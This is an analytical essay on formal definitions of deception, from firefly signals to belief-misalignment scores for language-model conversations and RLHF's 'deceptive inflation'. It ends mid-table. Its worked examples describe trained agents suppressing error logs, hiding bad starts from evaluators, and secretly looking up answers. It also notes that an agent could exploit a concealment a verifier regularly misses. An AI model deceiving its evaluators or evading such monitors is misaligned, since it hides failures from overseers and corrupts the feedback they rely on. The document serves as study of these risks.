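A lie that leaves the listener's action unchanged causes no task regret, even if the listener believes it. Some definitions therefore depend only on whether the listener's beliefs move away from the truth. Philosophers and biologists developed this approach for animal signals, because it makes little sense to ask what a firefly intends. Abdulhai and colleagues later built a similar measure for conversations between language models.

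### Fireflies that imitate a mate

In a sender-receiver game, the sender sees the state of the world and chooses a signal. The receiver sees only the signal and chooses an action. Signals have no fixed meaning. The information in a signal is the change it makes to the receiver's probabilities, and that change depends on when senders use the signal.

The philosopher Brian Skyrms used these games to define deception without intention. A signal misinforms if it raises the probability of a false state, and it deceives if the sender also gains by sending it. *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling* (Fallis and Lewis, 2017) calls such cases "functional deception", since fireflies, for example, have evolved to mislead predators or prey.

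The forum post *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* starts from a slightly different definition, in which a deceptive signal must both lower the log probability that the receiver assigns to the true state and benefit the sender. Rewarded signals become more common, so the second condition separates signals that mislead systematically from those that mislead by accident.

The post's example is a firefly exploring a new area, which contains a mate with probability 1/3, a predator with probability 1/6 and nothing with probability 1/2. At first only mates flash, so a flash raises the firefly's probability of a mate to 1. A predator that imitates the flash lowers the firefly's probability of a predator from 1/6 to 0 and eats the firefly. This is deception under both definitions.

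Over many generations, the prey adapt. If all mates and predators flash, a flash indicates a mate with probability 2/3 and a predator with probability 1/3. A predator's flash then no longer deceives on the post's definition, because it raises the probability of the true state, a predator, from 1/6 to 1/3. It still deceives on Skyrms's definition, because it also raises the probability of a false state, a mate, from 1/3 to 2/3.

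Fallis and Lewis accept that the flash seems deceptive but argue that it is "not actually misleading or deceptive". In a later paper, *Animal deception and the content of signals*, they offer a new account of what signals mean, under which the imitation does mislead the prey. Skyrms and Jeffrey Barrett take a signal's meaning from the situations where sender and receiver have a common interest. On their account, the flash means "mate", and a predator that uses it sends a false message.

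One problem with Skyrms's definition is that some perfectly cooperative signalling counts as deceptive under it, as Martínez points out in *Deception as Cooperation*. As a made-up example, suppose a weather lamp shows green for fair weather and red for rain or snow, and all three kinds of weather are equally likely. When it rains, the red lamp raises the probability of snow, a false state, from 1/3 to 1/2. The lamp's operator gains if people bring their coats, and so meets both conditions above.

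The logarithmic definition avoids this result because the probability of rain has also risen to 1/2. But both this definition and Skyrms's treat the operator and the predator alike, and most people would want to distinguish them.

The answer can also depend on how finely one divides the states. A commenter on the post imagines a population that is 49% good and 51% evil, where everyone tells the truth except for a few evil liars, who make up 2% of the total. A stranger says "I'm good". If the stranger is an evil liar, the listener's belief in "evil liar" moves closer to the truth, rising from 2% to about 4%, but their belief in "evil" moves further from it, falling from 51% to about 4%.

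### The formula for belief misalignment

Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) describe the world as a list of k facts, φ, where each fact is 1 if true and 0 if false. In the house sale, the facts are whether the house is big, has a garage, has a basement, has a backyard, and is in a quiet neighbourhood. Each utterance asserts, denies or omits each fact. The listener is the naive one from the house sale.

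Belief misalignment is the change in the listener's total error, divided by the number of utterances:

Misalignment = (1/n) × [ Σ |φᵢ − bₙ(i)| − Σ |φᵢ − b₀(i)| ]

The sums run over the facts, where b₀(i) is the probability the listener gives to fact i before the conversation and bₙ(i) is the probability after the speaker's n utterances. A positive score means the listener ended up further from the truth.

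The simplest house sale has one fact, whether the house is good, and one utterance. If the house is bad, φ is 0 and the buyer's error equals the buyer's belief. The lie raises this error from 0.3 to 0.89, so misalignment is 0.59. If the house is good, the same words lower the error from 0.7 to 0.11, so misalignment is −0.59. With a single fact and a single utterance, misalignment equals the belief regret calculated earlier, so the lie to the optimistic buyer again scores 0.45.

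In a longer conversation, only the buyer's first and last beliefs affect misalignment. Suppose the seller calls a bad house good, collects a deposit and then admits that it is bad. The naive buyer's belief returns to exactly 0.3, so misalignment is zero. Dividing by n also means that a lie scores lower when the speaker says more. A seller who tells the same lie and then makes four unrelated remarks scores 0.59 / 5 ≈ 0.12, even though the buyer is just as badly misled.

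Unlike the definitions for fireflies, misalignment does not require the speaker to gain, so it also counts accidents.

### Honest mistakes and literal truths

One kind of accident is an honest mistake. If a survey gives a 90% chance that a house is good, and the seller says so in good faith, misalignment is still 0.59 when the house turns out to be bad. Bertomeu and Cheynel (2026), in *Truth and Deception*, avoid this by comparing the receiver's belief with the sender's own belief instead of the facts. In their economic model, the sender pays a deception cost proportional to

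(P(r) − E[θ | s])²

Here θ is the state of the world, P(r) is the receiver's estimate of it after report r, and E[θ | s] is the sender's estimate given private signal s. After the seller reports the survey result, the buyer's belief is 0.89 and the seller's is 0.9. The squared distance between them is 0.0001, down from 0.36 before the report.

Bertomeu and Cheynel keep a separate cost for lying, which depends on how far the report departs from the literal truth. The two costs can conflict. If buyers expect every seller to exaggerate, they will discount a literal description and undervalue the house, so a seller would have to exaggerate to avoid deceiving them.

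In *Deception Aversion*, Elmshauser, Friedman and Jo (2025) report a laboratory experiment in which many subjects lied to avoid deceiving others. They estimate that 30% of subjects were averse to deception. Counting false statements would classify the subjects who lied for this reason as deceivers, but a measure based on beliefs would not.

### Comparing five measures with human ratings

Abdulhai and colleagues tested belief misalignment against four other measures. They had language models hold conversations in four settings: a house sale, nutrition advice, an appeal for a charity and a bargaining game over books, hats and balls. Twenty people then rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how deceptive the speaker was in 60 of these conversations, 15 from each setting.

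| Measure | What it captures | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Belief misalignment | Change in the distance between the listener's beliefs and the facts | 0.788 |
| "Deceptive regret" | Size of the changes in the listener's beliefs, in any direction | 0.738 |
| Deception count | Share of utterances that a language model judges deceptive | 0.672 |
| Falsehood count | Share of utterances that a language model judges false | 0.609 |
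| Deception rating | A language model's average rating of the utterances from 1 to 5 | 0.584 |

The "deceptive regret" in this table is a different measure from the regret in the 2024 paper. The honest seller whose deceptive regret was 2 has a misalignment of (0 − 2) / 3 ≈ −0.67, because the buyer's two errors disappeared over three utterances.

Surprisingly, a measure that ignores the truth came a close second, probably because large changes of belief in the rated conversations tended to make beliefs less accurate. If so, the sample contained few conversations like the honest seller's, which would best distinguish the two measures.

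The gap between 0.788 and 0.738 is also small for a sample of 60 conversations, which gives the higher figure a 95% confidence interval of about 0.67 to 0.87. A proper comparison would account for both measures having scored the same conversations, but the paper reports no such test. It also gives one correlation for all four settings together, so some of the agreement may come from differences between settings. The study gives reasonable evidence that people's judgements follow what happens to the listener's beliefs, but much weaker evidence for this formula.

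### Estimating what the listener believes

Nobody can observe the listener's beliefs directly, so a language model estimates them from the conversation. In the paper's worked examples, the model gives each fact a 0 or a 1, so a change in belief from 0.55 to 0.95 would probably not register. The paper is also inconsistent about which model does this. The main text describes a separate model with only the listener's information, but the appendix uses the judge, which also has the true facts.

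One worked example gives reason to doubt the estimates. A charity worker makes no false statements but omits unflattering facts, such as that the charity has not yet helped 100 children. The misalignment score is 0.25, which Abdulhai and colleagues attribute to false beliefs the donor formed because of these omissions, including the belief that the charity had already helped 100 children. But according to the listed estimates, the donor already held that belief before the conversation, so the belief adds nothing to the score.

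The score was zero just before the final estimate, and all of it comes from two changes in that estimate. The donor starts to believe the false claim that the charity has high administrative costs, and stops believing the true claim that it plans a community kitchen in Kenya, which the worker had talked about in almost every message. A real donor would be unlikely to draw either conclusion, and neither would help the worker raise money.

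If the worker's silence left the donor's errors unchanged, the correct score is zero, because the formula counts only changes. Anyone who agrees with Chisholm and Feehan that letting a false belief continue can be deception will find this too lenient.

Misalignment works better when evasive answers create a new false belief. In another example, a customer asks whether a laptop has a touchscreen, and the support agent praises its "vibrant, responsive panel". The customer ends up wrongly believing that the laptop has a touchscreen, a long battery life and a low weight. The deception count is zero because the agent never says anything clearly false, but misalignment is 0.6. (This figure matches the customer's three errors divided by the five facts, rather than the change per utterance in the formula.)

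Another way to test the measure is to tell the speaker to lie and see whether the score rises. Abdulhai and colleagues did this with eight models, all from 2024 or earlier. In the house sale, the instruction raised the average score of three models, lowered that of four and left one unchanged. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored 0.68 by default, 0.47 when told to lie and 0.75 when told to be honest. They suggest that safety training made some models resist the instruction to lie, and that models told to be honest may have added confusing caveats. The measure may also be failing to detect the lies.

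The scores in that test were rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Raw scores in the house sale generally ranged from −1 to 0.5. If the rescaling was linear over that range, a conversation that left the buyer's accuracy unchanged would score 0.67. The house sale's average of 0.419 would then correspond to a raw score of about −0.37, which would mean that buyers ended up better informed on average. If the rescaling instead used the formula's full theoretical range, a raw score of 0 would become 0.5, and 0.419 would still indicate an improvement. The paper describes an average of 0.41 across the settings as a non-trivial level of deception, but that does not follow from the number alone.

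### Which facts count?

The formula gives every fact the same weight. Suppose a buyer cares only about the size of a house but has wrong beliefs about its garage and basement. The seller corrects both errors and then lies about the size. The buyer's total error falls from 2 to 1, so misalignment is negative, but the buyer visits a house that is too small.

An analyst could weight each fact by its importance to the listener. The score would then depend on the weights as much as regret depends on the reward function. It also depends on which facts are listed. A lie about damp scores zero if damp is not on the list, and a lie about a garage counts twice if the list also includes covered parking.

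Weighting cannot guarantee that a higher score means a worse decision. Suppose again that a garage and a basement are worth 6 each to the buyer and a visit costs 8. The house has a garage but no basement, so a visit is actually worth −2. The buyer assigns probability 0.9 to a garage and 0.5 to a basement, which makes a visit seem worth 6 × 1.4 − 8 = 0.4. The seller then misleads the buyer about both, changing the buyer's probabilities to 0.2 for a garage and 0.6 for a basement. A visit now seems worth 6 × 0.8 − 8 = −3.2, so the buyer stays home and avoids losing 2. Both beliefs have become less accurate, so misalignment is positive whatever positive weights the analyst chooses, yet the buyer's decision has improved.

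A lie can also raise the listener's probability for the truth and still mislead them. Another commenter on *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* describes someone searching for an object that is equally likely to be north, south, east or west. Two thirds of witnesses want to help, and the rest want to mislead the seeker, so they name the opposite direction. The object is in the north, and a hostile witness says "south". Because the seeker knows that some witnesses lie, their probability for north rises from 1/4 to 1/3. But their probability for south rises from 1/4 to 2/3, so they walk in the worst possible direction.

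The seeker's beliefs have improved by the logarithmic measure. The sum of absolute errors, the kind of distance used in belief misalignment, also falls, from 1.5 to 1.33. But the sum of squared errors rises from 0.75 to 0.89, so whether this witness misled the seeker depends on which of these three common measures of distance from the truth is used.

### When a less accurate belief does harm

Sobel's separation of deception from damage offers a way to choose between distances. In a 2023 talk, Sobel pairs several distances with classes of decisions. In each pair, one belief is further from the truth than another by that distance exactly when it never gives any decision-maker in the class a better result and gives some a worse one.

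| The listener's decision | A new belief is further from the truth if |
|---|---|
| Any decision | The truth becomes less probable and every false state gains in the same proportion |
| Which option to choose, with one right option for each state | The truth loses ground to at least one false state and gains on none |
| What probabilities to state, with a logarithmic reward for accuracy | The truth becomes less probable |
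| Whether to accept a proposal | The wrong answer becomes more probable |

Sobel calls the first condition strong deception. It is the only one in the table that implies potential harm without any knowledge of what the listener wants, but few changes of belief satisfy it when there are more than two states. The second and third conditions cover more changes of belief but guarantee harm for narrower classes of decisions.

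A house that could be good, passable or bad illustrates the difference. Suppose a visit is worth 5 if the house is good or passable and −5 if it is bad. The buyer's probabilities for the three are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, so a visit has an expected value of −1 and the buyer stays home. The house is in fact passable, but the seller calls it good, and the buyer's probabilities change to 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The probability of the truth has fallen from 0.3 to 0.2, which counts as deception on the logarithmic measure. But the buyer's probability that the house is worth visiting, which it is, has risen from 0.4 to 0.9. The buyer visits and gains 5, although the same belief could lead the buyer to offer too much.

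The last row of the table also distinguishes the predatory firefly from the weather lamp. The prey must decide whether to approach. The predator's flash raises the prey's probability that a mate is present from 1/3 to 2/3 when there is none, so it is deceptive for that decision even after the prey have adapted. Someone who sees the red lamp must decide whether to go out without a coat. The lamp lowers that person's probability of fair weather from 1/3 to 0 when it is raining, so it is not deceptive for that decision.

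This solution requires knowing what the listener has to decide, which regulators often know. Sobel applies the framework to Volkswagen's diesel cars, which the company advertised as environmentally safe while hiding devices that defeated emissions tests. The false belief was that the cars were environmentally friendly, and the decision was whether to buy one. When a language model answers questions from millions of people, there is usually no single decision to consider.

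## Overestimated performance: deceiving an evaluator

In one common setting, the listener's decision is known in advance. Developers often train an AI system on the judgements of a human evaluator, who looks at examples of its behaviour and decides which are better. If bad behaviour looks good to the evaluator, training will reward it. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early case in which an AI was supposed to grasp a ball with a simulated robot hand. The evaluators watched on video and sometimes gave positive feedback when the hand was only in front of the ball.

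*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) defines deception in terms of how far the evaluator overestimates the agent's performance.

### True and observed return

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually starts with an evaluator choosing the better run in each of several pairs. A program uses these choices to work out a return for each run, and the agent then learns a policy that maximises return.

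Let G(x) be the true return of a run x, meaning the total reward by the evaluator's own standards. The evaluator does not see the whole run, only some observations O(x), such as a video or a log file. From these the evaluator forms a belief B over the runs that could have produced them. The observed return is the average return under that belief:

G_obs(x) = Σ B(x′ | O(x)) G(x′)

The sum is over all possible runs x′. Under this model, the evaluator usually picks the run with the higher observed return but sometimes makes mistakes, less often when the difference in return is large. The probability of preferring x to y is 1 / (1 + exp(−(G_obs(x) − G_obs(y)))), leaving out a constant that sets how noisy the choices are. For example, if the evaluator picks x over y in 73% of comparisons, the difference in observed return is about 1.

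Standard RLHF works backwards from the choices in this way, but assumes that the evaluator saw everything. With enough data, it therefore learns G_obs and treats it as G. The agent then maximises J_obs(π), the average observed return of its policy π, instead of J(π), the average true return.

### Inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues separate the evaluator's errors into two kinds. The overestimation error of a run, E⁺, is max(G_obs − G, 0), and the underestimation error, E⁻, is max(G − G_obs, 0). E⁺(π) and E⁻(π) are the averages of these errors over the runs that a policy π produces.

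They then define two ways for a policy to go wrong compared with a reference policy, which is normally the truly optimal one:

- **Deceptive inflation.** The policy has a higher average overestimation error than the reference policy and a higher J_obs.
- **Overjustification.** The policy has a lower average underestimation error than the reference policy but a lower J.

In an interview with Filan (2024), *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Scott Emmons, one of the paper's authors, illustrated deceptive inflation and overjustification with childhood memories. A child who is told to clean the house but wants to go out and play might sweep the dirt under the couch, which is deceptive inflation. A child might also keep carrying the broom through the living room so that the parents see the work. This is overjustification, because it corrects any impression that the child is idle but takes longer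 and disturbs people watching television.

The two definitions cover every case in which RLHF prefers a worse policy to the best one. The proof takes only a few lines. For any single run, at most one of the two errors is positive, and it equals the gap between the observed and true return. Therefore E⁺ − E⁻ = G_obs − G. Averaging over the runs of a policy gives

E⁺(π) − E⁻(π) = J_obs(π) − J(π)

Suppose that π looks better than the reference policy but is worse. J_obs is higher for π and J is lower, so the right-hand side is larger for π. The left-hand side must be larger too, which is possible only if E⁺ is higher, E⁻ is lower, or both. If E⁺ is higher, π meets the definition of deceptive inflation, because it also has a higher J_obs. If E⁻ is lower, π meets the definition of overjustification, because it also has a lower J.

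The paper's theorem applies this to the policy that RLHF selects and a truly optimal policy. It assumes that the same run always produces the same observations, that the RLHF policy is not truly optimal, and that the truly optimal policy does not maximise J_obs.

The result follows from simple accounting, so it is very general, but it doesn't show how large the errors are or how often real training produces them. "Overjustification" also covers some behaviour that doesn't justify anything to the evaluator. Suppose the best action is worth 10 but looks exactly like one worth −30, so an evaluator who considers them equally likely values it at −10. The agent instead takes an action worth 6, which the evaluator confuses with one worth 2 and values at 4. This agent counts as overjustifying because the evaluator underestimates it by 2 instead of 20, but it has only avoided an action that looks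 bad, without explaining anything.

### Hiding a failed installation

In the paper's main example, an agent installs software and an evaluator reads a log. Installing a first program is worth 1. The agent can then stop or try to install a second program, which succeeds with probability p. Success adds 10 and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress error messages, so that a failure leaves no trace in the log. The evaluator dislikes this, so a hidden failure subtracts 5 + r.

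If the log shows only the first program, the agent may have stopped there or hidden a failure. The evaluator's suspicion, q, is the probability that the agent hid a failure. With p = 0.5, q = 0.5 and r = 1, the agent's options compare as follows.

| Agent's plan | True value J | Observed value J_obs | Overestimation | Underestimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the first program | 1 | −2 | 0 | 3 |
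| Try the second, log any failure | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Try the second, hide any failure | 3 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

The best plan is to try the second program and log any failure, but RLHF selects the plan that hides failures. This is deceptive inflation because its overestimation error and observed value are both higher than the best plan's.

The two plans for installing the second program differ only when the installation fails. A logged failure costs the agent 5 in the evaluator's estimate. A hidden one costs q(5 + r), because the evaluator thinks it happened with probability q and otherwise assumes that the agent stopped. Concealment therefore pays as long as

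q < 5 / (5 + r)

When r is 1, the agent benefits from hiding a failure unless the evaluator is more than 83% sure that a gap in the log means a hidden failure. This threshold falls to 50% when r is 5 and to 20% when r is 20. The chance of success doesn't affect the threshold, since the agent only has something to hide when it fails. Lang and colleagues trained simulated agents with different values of q and r, and the agents switched from hiding failures to logging them exactly where the formula predicts.

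This calculation holds q fixed. If an agent always tries the second program and always hides failures, every such gap is a hidden failure. An ideal evaluator who knew this policy would therefore have q = 1 and would not be fooled.

### When suspicion backfires

Suspicion helps only if the second program is worth trying. Suppose its chance of success is just 0.1, so the best plan is to stop after the first program. With q = 0.9 and r = 1, the values are:

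| Agent's plan | True value J | Observed value J_obs | Overestimation | Underestimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the first program | 1 | −4.4 | 0 | 5.4 |
| Try the second, log any failure | −2.5 | −2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Try the second, hide any failure | −3.4 | −2.86 | 0.54 | 0 |

The evaluator is now suspicious enough to prevent the agent from hiding failures, but also suspects an agent that sensibly stops. RLHF therefore selects an installation that will probably fail, because the failure will at least be visible. This is overjustification, and it lowers the true value by 3.5.

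No level of suspicion makes RLHF choose the best plan here. Trying the second program and hiding any failure always looks better than stopping, since it either produces the same log or visibly succeeds. A less suspicious evaluator would get the plan that hides failures, which is even worse.

The paper's second example reverses the problem. The log normally shows only errors, so a successful second installation looks the same as stopping. Success is worth 5 and failure −1. The agent can also turn on detailed logging, which proves that the installation succeeded but carries a penalty of 1 for wasting the evaluator's attention. With p = 0.5, the best plan is to try installing the second program with normal logging.

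If the evaluator reads a quiet log as a success with probability 0.9, RLHF selects an agent that stops after the first program. The evaluator values the agent's work at 5.5, although it is worth 1. The agent hides nothing, but it lets the evaluator assume that the job is done, which is similar to the omissions that Chisholm and Feehan counted as deception. If the probability is 0.1, RLHF instead selects an agent that logs in detail, which is overjustification.

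### Modelling what the evaluator sees

RLHF goes wrong in these examples because it assumes that the evaluator sees everything. Lang and colleagues also tested a version that uses the exact beliefs the evaluator forms from each log to find rewards that would explain the evaluator's choices.

| Setting | Standard RLHF | RLHF with the evaluator's beliefs | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures can be hidden, p = 0.5, suspicion 0.5 | Hides failures | Hides failures | Logs failures |
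| Failures can be hidden, p = 0.1, suspicion 0.9 | Tries and logs failures | Stops | Stops |
| Success is quiet, p = 0.5, trust 0.9 | Stops | Tries with normal logging | Tries with normal logging |
| Success is quiet, p = 0.5, trust 0.1 | Tries with detailed logging | Tries with normal logging | Tries with normal logging |

Standard RLHF failed in all four settings, while the version that modeled the evaluator's beliefs found the best plan in three. Lang and colleagues attribute the success in the second row to luck, because their theory did not guarantee it. The evaluator was simulated, and the program was given its exact beliefs and choice probabilities. The experiment is a useful check on the mathematics, but it does not show that anyone could model a real evaluator well enough.

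Better modelling also improves the agent's actions without improving the evaluator's beliefs. In the second row, the agent correctly stops after the first program, but the evaluator still underestimates it by 5.4.

### Why a correct model may not be enough

The failure in the first row occurs because the evaluator's choices don't fully reveal the value of each outcome. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. If the evaluator considers both cases equally likely, the choices reveal only that the two kinds of success are worth 10 on average. The true values are both 10, but the evaluator would make the same choices if success were worth 0 with normal logging and 20 with errors suppressed.

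With the second set of values, trying and logging failures would be worth 1 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (−5) = −1.5, while suppressing errors would be worth 1 + 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × (−6) = 8. An agent trained on these values would suppress errors, even with a correct model of the evaluator and unlimited data.

In general, adding some function G′ to the true return leaves the evaluator's choices unchanged if its average is zero under the belief that each observation produces:

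Σ B(x | o) G′(x) = 0 for every observation o

In the example, G′ is −10 for one kind of success and +10 for the other. G′ must also be a sum of rewards for individual states, because the model assumes the true return has this form. Lang and colleagues call the set of all such functions the ambiguity. They prove that even a perfect learner can recover the true return only up to this ambiguity and an added constant. The constant doesn't affect which policy is best.

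Sometimes the learner can resolve the ambiguity by using other runs. In the example with quiet successes, stopping and succeeding leave the same log, but the learner can work out the value of stopping. Doing nothing is worth 0 and failing immediately is worth −1, so a failure lowers the value by 1. Installing the first program and then failing is worth 0, so installing it and stopping is worth 1. If the evaluator values the quiet log at 5.5 and believes with probability 0.9 that it came from a success, a run with a quiet success is worth (5.5 − 0.1 × 1) / 0.9 = 6, which is correct.

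Small errors in the model of the evaluator's beliefs lead to only small errors in the inferred return when there is no ambiguity, but when there is ambiguity, the learner might even choose a return function whose best policy is worse than the policy from standard RLHF.

Specifying the beliefs is also difficult, since nobody forms a probability for every possible sequence of states. Lang and Forré instead describe an evaluator's belief by features, such as how far the ball seems to have been grasped. If a developer knows that the evaluator thought the robot hand was holding the ball, they can interpret the positive feedback as favouring grasping rather than placing the hand in front of the camera. The ambiguity disappears if every combination of features that can occur is a linear combination of the evaluator's beliefs across all observations.

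The developer does not need to know the evaluator's exact features either. A model without ambiguity is enough if it can represent every return function and every pattern of feedback that the true model allows. Lang and Forré suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI model, but their work is theoretical and does not test this.

### Why call it deception?

Lang and colleagues base the name on Park and colleagues' definition of deception. The increase in overestimation corresponds to the false beliefs in that definition, and the increase in J_obs corresponds to the outcome other than the truth, since training rewards the agent for looking good.

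The first part of this translation is narrower than Park and colleagues' wording because it counts only errors about reward. If an evaluator wrongly believes that a successful agent left error messages on, the overestimation error is zero because success earns the same reward with messages on or off. In the interview with Filan, Emmons defended this restriction by arguing that an agent that stands still leaves people ignorant of what is on page 79 of the phone book, and it would be odd to call that deceptive. Counting only errors about reward limits the definition to things the evaluator cares about.

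*RLHS* (2025) criticises Lang and colleagues' model for confining the user's utility to the time of the interaction. A user who wrongly believes that a program is installed may rely on it the next day, and the model's return would not include the resulting loss unless the run were extended to cover it.

Like Carson's definition, theirs does not require the agent to do harm. If the evaluator doesn't mind hidden failures, r is 0, and hiding a failure has the same true value as logging it. The agent that hides failures still has a higher overestimation error and a higher J_obs, so it counts as deceptive.

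### The choice of reference policy

Whether a policy counts as deceptive depends on the policy it is compared with. In the first installation example, the agent that hides failures is deceptive compared with one that logs them, because its overestimation error is 1.5 instead of 0. A hopeless agent might instead attempt the second installation without the first program, always fail and always hide the failure. If the evaluator is just as suspicious of an empty log, the hopeless agent's overestimation error is 3, so the first agent is not deceptive compared with it.

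Emmons told Filan that the authors had considered letting users of the definition choose any reference policy, but decided that this would give users too much control over the result. The definition instead uses the truly optimal policy, which only has to do the task as well as possible, so the agent isn't compared with an imaginary teacher who explains everything.

Filan pointed out that the optimal policy might happen to tell people many things that are hard to explain, so an ordinary agent that failed to do so could count as deceptive. The objection is fair, because the optimal policy may be far beyond anything that training could produce, and it is strange to call an agent dishonest for falling short of it.

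The opposite problem is that a truly optimal policy can never be deceptive compared with itself, however wrong the evaluator is about it. Suppose a safe action is worth 6 and looks the same to the evaluator as a success worth 10, which the agent could achieve only by taking a large risk. The safe action may be the best choice, but an evaluator who considers the two equally likely values it at 8. Under the definition, this overestimate isn't deception, which seems right if the agent had no better way to act. But an optimal agent that lied to the evaluator wouldn't be deceptive either, as long as the lie didn't lower the true return.

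The proof works for any reference policy, optimal or not, that is truly better than the agent's policy but looks worse to the evaluator. A freely chosen reference may not meet these conditions, in which case the theorem does not apply.

### Deception by trial and error

The definition also leaves out intention. Emmons said the authors deliberately avoided claims about the agent's mental processes, such as whether it can reason about what the evaluator believes. They had in mind an agent that learns by trial and error that some behaviour earns better feedback.

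As a result, an agent can meet the definition by chance. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, describes a system that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on insider information and another to decide whether to admit it. In a quarter of cases it trades and denies doing so, but it does not choose the denial for its effect on anyone. Similarly, in the installation example, an agent that flips a coin to decide whether to suppress error messages counts as deceptive, because it has an overestimation error of 0.75 and an observed value of 4, compared with 0 and 3.5 for the honest agent.

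Emmons and Filan discussed a similar case, in which a robot opens a refrigerator door and a confused person concludes that it has cleaned the whole house. Emmons answered that the definition fits ordinary usage best when the policy is the result of optimisation. Training favours opening the door only if doing so earns better feedback, in which case the robot will learn to open it for that reason.

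This is a good defence of applying the word to trained agents, though it adds a condition that the formula lacks. The installation experiment supports this defence. The trained agents stopped hiding failures once the evaluator was suspicious enough that hiding them no longer helped, whereas a coin-flipping agent would not have changed its behaviour. The training process therefore selected concealment because of what the evaluator would believe.

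Shkolnikov considers Park and colleagues' definition useful for classifying risks but too coarse to explain why a system behaves as it does. The same applies here, since an agent that has learned to suppress error messages may do so out of habit, without representing the evaluator at all. Definitions based on intention try to identify the agent's own aim.

An agent can also inflate its performance by hiding bad luck. Suppose each run starts by chance in a state worth −10 or a state worth 2, and the evaluator cannot tell them apart. From the bad state, the agent could move to the good one and collect the 2, for a total of −8. But this move would reveal the bad start, because only runs that start badly include it. If the agent skips the move, the true total is −10, but an evaluator who considers both starts equally likely estimates −4. RLHF therefore teaches the agent to give up 2 in true reward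 to hide the bad start.

Filan suggested that overjustification might be good when an AI sacrifices some performance to keep people informed, especially if they need to know what went wrong before designing the next version. By definition, the information is worth less than the lost performance under the evaluator's reward function, but that function may undervalue oversight. Filan also compared overjustification to costly signalling in economics, where someone accepts a loss to prove they have a good quality. Emmons noted that, unlike in costly signalling, the evaluator bears the loss and the agent gets the benefit.

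### Making concealment unprofitable

Developers can penalise the agent when somebody discovers the deception, instead of modelling the evaluator's beliefs. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) adds a monitor that reads the full record of a run and either accuses the agent of deception or clears it. A separate verifier checks the accusation, and the agent receives a penalty if the verifier confirms it.

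They call J_obs − J the evaluation error. If the verifier is perfect and some truly optimal policy is honest, deception stops paying when every deceptive policy satisfies

expected verified penalty > its evaluation error − evaluation error of the honest optimal policy

In the first installation example, the evaluation error is 1.5 for the agent that hides failures and 0 for the honest one. Since half of all installations fail, a penalty of more than 3 for each hidden failure would meet the condition. A penalty of just over 2 would be enough, because hiding failures raises the observed value by only 1. The other 0.5 of the evaluation error comes from the loss in true value.

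An imperfect verifier can also work. Suppose it should score a correct accusation as c, a correct all-clear as 0 and a mistake by the monitor as −c. Li and colleagues prove that the guarantee still holds if the verifier's average score for any case is off by less than c/2 and the penalty is large enough to allow for these errors.

They tested the method on small language models. In a search task where the models could secretly look up the correct answers, those trained only for success made this unauthorised lookup in almost every case. Training with the monitor reduced this to 0.0%.

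The measured verifier errors were between 0.18c and 0.49c, below the limit. However, these figures come from average error rates, while the theorem requires the limit to hold for every possible run. An agent that found one kind of concealment the verifier regularly missed could still benefit from using it.

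## Intention: deception in structural causal games

The definition of deceptive inflation can cover both an agent that suppresses error messages out of habit and one that does so to mislead the evaluator. Ward and colleagues (2023) wanted a definition that separates the two. They keep the intention and disbelief conditions from Carson's account of deception, but define belief and intention by how an agent would act if circumstances were different, so the definition can be applied without looking inside the agent.

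### Games drawn as causal graphs

Working out how an agent would have acted in other circumstances requires a causal model. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) provides one called the structural causal game. It is a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects. Chance variables describe the environment, decision variables are the agents' choices, and utility variables are their payoffs. An arrow into a decision shows what the agent observes before choosing.

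In the house sale, arrows run from the house's quality to the seller's message, from the message to the buyer's choice, and from that choice to both payoffs. An arrow also runs from the house's quality to the buyer's payoff, but none runs to the buyer's choice, because the buyer can't see the quality.

All the randomness comes from hidden background variables, and a setting is one complete draw of these variables. A setting and a policy for every agent together determine everything else, so we can recalculate the same events with one change. Suppose a naive buyer heard the seller praise a house, visited it and found that it was bad. To work out what would have happened if the seller had kept quiet, we infer the setting from these events, replace the praise with silence and recalculate, which shows that the buyer would have stayed home.

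An MDP can be drawn as such a graph by repeating the same pattern for each time step. The state and the action have arrows to the next state and the reward, and the state has an arrow to the action because the agent observes the state. Adding decisions and utilities for other agents gives a stochastic game, which is an MDP with several decision-makers. One can also treat the choice of a whole policy as a single decision.

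With several agents, the effect of a change depends on whether they know about it before they choose their policies. In Hammond and colleagues' example, a firm hires workers without knowing who is lazy, and a degree can signal hard work. If a lottery decides who goes to university and the firm knows this, it ignores degrees and hires everyone, which gives workers an average payoff of 4.25. If someone secretly forces all workers to attend, the firm keeps its old hiring rule and the average can be as low as −1.5.

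### Three definitions

Ward and colleagues call the two agents the signaller and the target. Their definitions are as follows:

- An agent *believes* a proposition if it acts as though it knew the proposition to be true, and would have acted differently had it known the proposition to be false.
- An agent *intends* to influence a variable if that influence was its reason for acting. Had the effect been guaranteed anyway, it would have chosen differently. The outcome it intends to bring about is the best possible one for it.
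- A signaller *deceives* a target about a proposition if the signaller intends to bring about the target's decision, the target believes the proposition although it is false, and the signaller does not believe it.

Philosophers would call the first of these acceptance rather than belief, since someone can act as though a claim were certain while doubting it. Ward and colleagues argue that acceptance is what matters when agents have incentives to influence each other's behaviour.

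### The war game

In the main example, the signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. It knows its strength and chooses to defend or retreat. The target sees this choice but not the signaller's strength, and decides whether to attack. The target gets 1 for attacking a weak signaller or leaving a strong one alone, and 0 otherwise. The signaller gets 2 if the target doesn't attack, plus 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak.

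In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. In one equilibrium of this game, the signaller always defends and the target attacks only if the signaller retreats. Against this target, the signaller's options compare as follows.

| Signaller's policy | Utility if strong | Utility if weak | Signaller's average | Target's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
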